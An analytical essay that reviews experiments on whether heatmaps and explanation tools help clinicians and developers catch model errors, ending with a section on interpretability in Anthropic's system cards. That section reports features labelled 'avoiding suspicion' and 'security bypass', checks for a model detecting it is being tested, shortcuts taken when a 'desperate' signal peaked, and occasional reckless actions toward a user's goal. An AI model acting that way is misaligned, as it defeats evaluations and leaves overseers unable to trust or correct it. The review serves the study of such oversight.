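They also report that 31 percent of the changes prompted by explanations were wrong. There were only two possible answers, so the other 69 percent must have corrected errors. A net gain of 0.8 points then implies that the doctors changed only about 2 percent of their answers at this step (0.8 / (0.69 − 0.31)). That is perhaps 16 changes in the study, too few for a precise estimate of how often such changes are wrong. The evidence is stronger that doctors rarely changed their answers after seeing the heatmap.

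The model was right on 88 percent of these scans, so a doctor who copied it would have done about as well as the doctors who used both its prediction and the heatmap. Jin and colleagues found that doctors changed their answers only when they disagreed with the model, and that their answers became more like the model's. The doctors could have outperformed the model if the heatmaps had helped them recognise its errors.

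The doctors also rated from 0 to 10 how well each heatmap agreed with their own judgement. Among four examples that Jin and colleagues chose to illustrate the range, one map for a correct prediction averaged 3.1 and one for an incorrect prediction averaged 6.7. This suggests that a plausible map can accompany a wrong answer, although Jin and colleagues question the recorded diagnosis for the scan with the incorrect prediction.

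The heatmap always came last, so doctors had already committed to an answer twice and may have been reluctant to change it again. But they also got a third look at the scan, which should have favoured the heatmap.

### A deliberately biased model

The model in the neurosurgeon study made only three errors on the 25 scans. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the effect of errors more directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) by training some models to be biased. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

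Each participant first assessed two patients without a model, then six with model predictions. Three of the six had predictions from a standard model, and the other three had biased predictions. Participants were randomly assigned to see the predictions with or without heatmaps. Unaided accuracy was 73.0 percent. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

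| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased predictions was much larger than the benefit from the standard ones. With heatmaps the harm was 2.3 points smaller, but the confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps might therefore have prevented more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse. They are very unlikely to have prevented all of it, which would have required a difference of about 11 points.

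In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one of the biases. A model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density. Bones thin with age, so a network can use bone density to estimate a patient's age. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician has to see that it highlights bone, realise that thin bones are not a sign of pneumonia, and discount the prediction. The accuracy figures don't show which step failed.

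This study resembles the planted-fault experiments, except that the viewers were clinicians and the researchers measured their diagnoses instead of asking whether they would recommend the model. Medical training apparently wasn't enough to make the heatmaps a reliable safeguard. However, the study used written cases, and a doctor might check a surprising prediction more carefully when a real patient is at risk.

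Ud Din and colleagues mention a mammography experiment with a similar result. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heatmaps didn't reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, whether shown alone or with numerical information. The experimenters designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty attribution algorithm can't account for the result.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a later randomized experiment on explanations in words, in which 101 radiologists diagnosed patients with help from GPT-4, now an old language model. They received a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. According to the trade report *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists were most accurate with the step-by-step reasoning, even though the researchers had left the model's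 errors in. Step-by-step reasoning is a promising alternative to a heatmap, but this result doesn't answer Jabbour and colleagues' question, because average accuracy could rise if radiologists accepted more right diagnoses while still accepting the wrong ones.

### Three radiologists and 24 patients

Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists looked for cancer in 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and they read about 25 percent faster.

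The 912 images came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each. The rise in accuracy from 96.7 to 99.9 percent corresponds to a drop from about 30 errors per radiologist to about one. That difference of about 29 images is smaller than the number from a single patient, so a radiologist could produce it by changing her mind about one patient. Treating the images as 912 separate tests therefore greatly exaggerates the evidence.

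The radiologists also read the same images twice in a fixed order, and Nady and colleagues describe no waiting period between the readings. Familiarity alone could explain the faster reading and some of the corrected errors. They also report no comparison with the model's output alone. The final model was right on 99.5 percent of the test images, so if a bright patch on the heatmap revealed the model's answer, radiologists could improve just by following that answer.

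The study provides useful evidence that the maps usually highlighted the lesion. The brightest part of the map fell on the lesion 91 percent of the time, and the overlap between the highlighted regions and the radiologists' outlines averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results do not show that the maps made the radiologists better at diagnosis.

### Radiographers and a weak model

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a different method to separate the heatmap from the model's answer. They showed the heatmap first. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each assessed up to three examinations of bones in the hand or arm. The model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study.

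For each image, participants judged whether the bone was abnormal, saw the heatmap, and judged again. After the last image in an examination, they saw the model's prediction with a confidence percentage. The table gives accuracy on examinations that showed a fracture or another abnormality.

| Group | Before any help (%) | After the heatmap (%) | After the verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 63.3 | 50.7 | 59.9 |
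| Qualified radiographers | 68.4 | 64.5 | 84.8 |

Averaged over the two groups, accuracy fell by about eight points after participants saw the heatmap, a statistically significant drop, and rose above its starting level after they saw the verdict. The rise is harder to interpret than the fall because participants judged single images before and after the heatmap, but after the verdict they judged whole examinations, which showed the bone from several angles.

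After seeing the heatmap, students changed their minds in 23.5 percent of cases and qualified radiographers in 14.3 percent. After the verdict, the figures were 32.7 and 19.3 percent. When the model was wrong, the heatmap and verdict together lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3. Experience seems to offer some protection against the model's errors, though the two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly and the samples were small.

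On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers, but participants still followed wrong verdicts. A fall makes sense for a model that is right 57 percent of the time, though participants never learned the correct diagnoses, and the final average excludes those who quit early. By the end, participants had seen both heatmaps and verdicts, so the study can't show which of the two lowered their trust.

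Participants could use any device, and 43 percent used a mobile phone, which may be why overall accuracy was only about 52 percent before they received any help. Radiologists with proper screens might be less easily misled by a heatmap. Experienced readers often find these maps unconvincing. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers trained to interpret X-rays disagreed with a model's heatmaps 45.8 percent of the time and agreed with them perfectly only 22.2 percent of the time.

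### Finding a lesion and judging it

A heatmap is most likely to help when the hard part for the doctor is finding the abnormality. If a radiologist has overlooked a small lung nodule or a hairline fracture, a coloured patch can direct her to it. She doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning, or even its diagnosis, because she can check the image herself, and ruling out a false alarm takes her a few seconds.

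A heatmap has to be accurate to help a radiologist, and it can fail on small lesions. Nady and colleagues found that the few lesions their heatmaps missed or barely highlighted were typically under 3 millimetres across or had low contrast. A hurried radiologist might also search uncoloured areas less carefully. A fair test would use images with small findings that doctors often miss, and compare reading with heatmaps to reading with the model's answer alone.

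A neurosurgeon grading a brain tumour can usually see the tumour without help and needs to know how aggressive it is. A heatmap may correctly highlight the tumour whether the model answers "glioblastoma" or "lower grade", without showing which features of the tumour led to the answer. Jin and colleagues say this is why their heatmaps failed to expose errors. The neuron labels in the melanoma audit at least named features, such as plasters and red skin, that a doctor could accept or reject as reasons.

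A heatmap that marks the correct location can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that when a model was wrong, correct explanations misled people into agreeing with it. Explanations helped when they and the model's answer were both right or both wrong, and did harm otherwise. A doctor can't use this as a rule because she would need to know already whether the answer was right.

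A heatmap can help a doctor spot a model's mistake when it highlights something irrelevant, such as a hospital tag, but only if she looks at it critically. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when a model's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A heatmap also won't reveal the error if a network uses the growth plates in a child's hand but gets wrong how far they have closed, because the colour will be where a radiologist expects it.

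## How developers use the tools and what they say of them

Clinicians usually receive a finished model, but its developers could inspect it and repair its faults. Experiments show little about whether developers do this in ordinary work, because an experimenter hands people a heatmap and asks about it. At work, a developer has to decide whether to open the tool at all, which images to look at, when to stop and whether the model is good enough to release, perhaps with a deadline close and customers who would suffer from a mistake. Researchers can study these decisions by watching and interviewing developers. But nobody knows every fault in a real model, so an observer can't tell how many faults a developer missed, and usually can't tell whether the developer would have found the others without the tool.

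### What practitioners want to see

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues received 27 responses to an online questionnaire for their survey of visualization and trust. Nearly all the respondents had studied computer science or a related subject, and about half had a doctorate, but a third had used machine learning in only a few projects. The questionnaire described an imaginary project with real data on diabetes. Respondents scored each of 15 proposals from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

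Most scores were 4 or 5. Proposals to show the source and quality of the data and the outcomes of "what if" scenarios mostly got a 5. Displays of important features and of the model's decisions, which are closer to heatmaps, mostly got a 4. One respondent illustrated why the data matter with a study of Parkinson's patients wearing wrist sensors, in which the model counted activities such as cutting grass as tremor. A picture of what the model responded to might well have looked correct, because the shaking was real.

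Respondents rejected only the proposal that a single well-designed performance metric is enough to judge a model, without further steps such as visualization. Most rated it 1 or 2, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. But someone who rejects a single metric might want several metrics, or a test on data from another hospital, rather than visualization.

The questionnaire's title, "How Would Visualization Help Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models?", presupposes that visualization helps, and people who doubted this may have been less likely to answer. The scores therefore reflect what a small and probably sympathetic group would like. They are weak evidence that the group would use visualization or that it would calibrate their trust.

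The answers also included a warning that people who guide training by visual inspection may "fish" for the results they want and so invalidate the model's statistical significance. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a network, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent, and keeps the one that does best on 100 images. If the versions make independent errors, that one will typically score about 87 percent by luck. Choosing the version whose heatmaps look most sensible carries a similar risk.

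### Data scientists and misread charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched data scientists use two popular tools. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work, then built these problems into a task for eleven others. Each participant got 1994 census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of the tools. One tool, InterpretML, draws a curve for each feature in a model that adds the curves up to make its prediction. The other uses SHAP to explain a more complex model made of decision trees.

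One problem imitated a careless way of filling in missing values. The researchers changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the predictions jump at 38.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced by the average | 4 |
| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
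| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Too few misclassified cases to suggest improvements | 8 |

The test was generous because the researchers asked a question about every problem and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing it. Participants also didn't need a chart to realise that data from 1994 are old or that 20 cases are few. They noticed the other four problems in 11 of 44 attempts, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

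One participant saw the jump at 38, couldn't explain it, and decided it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly. Another ran a test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and was satisfied. The agreement was a reason to think the chart was faithful, but the fault was in the data, so even a faithful chart would reproduce it. Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. Two others instead made little use of the tools because the charts lacked the explanations they expected.

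Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning, using the same data and models. For about half, they rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw these nonsensical charts were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated the model about as ready for deployment. About two thirds of all participants rated it favourably for deployment. In Lai and Tan's experiment, random highlighting similarly led people to follow a classifier more often.

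Only 5.6 percent of participants accurately described the score axis on the charts that explained single predictions, and 54.6 percent didn't understand it at all. On the other two kinds of chart, 1.9 percent described it accurately. Participants read InterpretML's charts more accurately than SHAP's, so better design can help. More experienced participants were less willing to deploy the model and less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. The last two correlations are weak, at −0.17 and −0.27, though Kaur and colleagues call them strong.

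Neither model was a deep network, and Kaur and colleagues list the use of tabular data as a limitation. Trouble with axes may not apply to image heatmaps, which have none, although viewers can misunderstand what the colours represent. People probably also explain away odd results from deep networks, because that habit doesn't depend on the kind of model.

### Looking for bugs in image models

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 practitioners about an imaginary image classifier that tells blind people which room they are in. All had worked in companies or public organisations for at least three years. They saw the classifier's accuracy, some example images and a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often the model mistakes each class for another. They described how they would decide whether to deploy it.

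Attribution maps were the only explanation method that participants brought up themselves, except for one who also mentioned t-SNE. They described four uses for the maps:

- finding features that might explain a wrong answer
- judging from the maps' overall shape whether the network had overfitted
- checking a random sample of images just before deployment
- showing clients or colleagues how the model works

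One experienced developer said they measure success by accuracy first, then use explanations to show clients why a successful model works. Clients who see saliency maps only from models that have already passed the accuracy test are unlikely to see one that lowers their trust. Another participant said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." A developer who follows that rule would not inspect a network that scores that well by reading the hospital tag.

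Some participants didn't know or had forgotten that a model can reach right answers through the wrong features, and others didn't mind as long as the answers were right. Only three tested a suspected cause before trying to correct it. One of them proposed covering everything that wasn't white in a kitchen photograph to see whether the score for "kitchen" rose. Most would change the data or the model and see whether the results improved, but results can improve for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause.

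People who describe what they would do with an imaginary model may leave out things they do at work. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues instead gave 18 practitioners a working classifier of ten bird species with planted faults. All the training images of one woodpecker species contained a cactus, but some test images didn't, so the classifier made visible errors. The hooded merganser appeared with water in both the training and test images, so the classifier could recognise it by the water without losing accuracy.

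Participants had an hour with a tool that combined SmoothGrad maps, a confusion matrix, a search function and lists of features described in words. The lists came from crowd workers' descriptions of what the maps highlighted. On average, participants identified 3.5 bugs along with a suitable correction, and two thirds of them met the researchers' standard for success. These results are more encouraging than those from most of the planted-fault experiments, perhaps because people could move between several displays and check a first impression against more images.

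Three experienced participants found fewer than two bugs, and the researchers left them out of the charts of results. The sessions began with free exploration, but the researchers later raised four specific failures, so the average includes bugs that people found with prompting. Participants didn't think to look for faults behind right answers unless prompted, though some came across such faults by accident while investigating errors.

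Participants also drew wrong conclusions from the displays. One decided after a few images that the network relied too much on colour, then looked for more images that fitted this idea and didn't search for other bugs. Others assumed that whatever a map highlighted in a correct answer must be a good reason for it. All but one participant preferred pictures to words, and the most experienced mostly kept to the familiar maps. But the lists of words helped five participants quickly spot suspicious features such as "cactus" and "water". Balayn and colleagues had no group that looked for the same bugs without explanations, so the study can't show how much the tool helped.

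### ActiVis at Facebook

In *ActiVis*, Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2018) describe a tool that developers could use on their own models. They designed it with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook, starting in 2016, and installed it on the company's internal platform for training models. Once a developer adds three function calls to the training code, anyone who trains the model gets a link to the display.

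The main display is a grid in which each column is a neuron and each row is a single example or the average of a group, such as all questions that begin with "What is". Darker dots mean stronger activity. A t-SNE projection appears next to the grid, and users choose which layer to view from a diagram of the whole network.

Three employees tried the latest version in one-hour sessions, using text classifiers and data from their own work. Two were building models to detect what a writer wants, such as a ride somewhere. They kept test sentences whose correct labels they knew, and liked being able to compare how the model's neurons responded to these and to other sentences. The third, a data scientist, noticed that some neurons never responded and that very different texts produced surprisingly similar activity, and decided to change some training settings.

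Here a developer with a real task used a picture to make a decision, but Kahng and colleagues don't report whether the new settings improved the model. In a scenario they wrote after talking to several teams, a scientist called Alice notices inactive neurons, trains new models with different settings and gets better results, but that improvement wasn't measured. Most of the 52 papers in Subramonyam and Hullman's audit also don't report the effect of an action.

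Kahng and colleagues also give no figures for how many employees used ActiVis, how often they used it, or whether they found more faults than colleagues without it. The researchers planned a long-term study of its effect on Facebook's work. The deployment does show that such a tool can run on a company's large models and datasets. The default settings suit routine checks better than a search for rare faults, because the display samples only about 1,000 examples. If a spurious signal appears in one example in 10,000, a random sample of that size has only about a 10 percent chance of containing it.

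### Inspecting language models before release

Anthropic now inspects the internal features of language models when assessing them for release. It publishes the results in system cards, which are long reports on a model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, includes an alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developers intend. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card, describes the assessment's behavioural tests and analyses of the model's internals.

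According to another summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that mattered causally. The labels for these features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". Such labels are names for patterns of activity, and they can be wrong, as "plant" was for a feature that also responded to factories.

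Inspection could be especially useful for finding out whether a model detects that it is being tested. Ordinary tests can't show that a model behaves well only during tests, just as they can't show that the X-ray network is right only when the tag is present, because they all contain the cue. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, explains that Anthropic looked for signs of such awareness in the model's internal activity, including cases where the model's text didn't mention a test. Its researchers then suppressed this activity to see whether it affected the model's behaviour, much as pasting the tag onto images of other hands tests whether the tag affects the X-ray network's answers.

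Anthropic also tracked internal signals that it associates with emotions. *Overview*, another summary of the card, reports that signals for negative emotions rose when the model failed repeatedly at a task, and that in some cases the model took a shortcut when the signal labelled "desperate" peaked. Repeated failure could lead to both, so the timing doesn't prove that the signal caused the shortcut. The signal could still be a useful warning if it comes before most shortcuts and rarely appears otherwise.

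Behaviour seems to have carried more weight in Anthropic's overall judgements. In its summary for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic first ranks the model against earlier ones by tests of behaviour. It then brings in its analyses of internals when discussing reckless actions that the model sometimes takes to reach a user's goal. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are also evidence from behaviour. Giving behaviour more weight is sensible as long as nobody knows how often inspection of features misses a dangerous tendency.

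### Choosing prompts for a digital textbook

For *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (August 2026), Coscia, Duwal and colleagues worked for a year with learning engineers, who build educational software. The engineers' digital textbook asks students to summarise what they have read, and a language model talks to those whose summaries are too weak. The engineers had written five prompts for the model's last message and needed to choose one.

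Twelve engineers read 30 pairs of replies to real students and picked the better one in each pair. For half the pairs, they also saw a panel with 20 automatic measures, which flagged problems such as difficult wording or giving away an answer. The panel could highlight the words responsible, because the engineers had said they wouldn't act on a flag they couldn't check.

On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.40 without the panel and 0.49 with it, both below the usual standard of 0.67. With only twelve raters, a difference of this size could be due to chance. The panel may also have changed which prompts people preferred. Without it, they chose the prompt with the most flagged problems 50 times and the one with the fewest 38 times. With it, they chose each 43 times, though the prompt with the most problems still won overall.

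People who follow the same flags will agree more even if the flags are wrong, so greater agreement doesn't mean better judgement. Coscia and colleagues had no independent measure of which replies helped students most. The raters had a separate list of teaching goals, so the prompt with the most flags may have been the right choice. Four of the twelve had helped design the measures or the displays, which could have made them more willing to follow the panel.

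A company could test the visual tool on a real task by planting a known fault, such as reliance on a hospital tag, in copies of a network that its developers are about to review. It would give the tool to half of the teams and count how many teams in each half find the fault before approving the network. It would not release the faulty copies.
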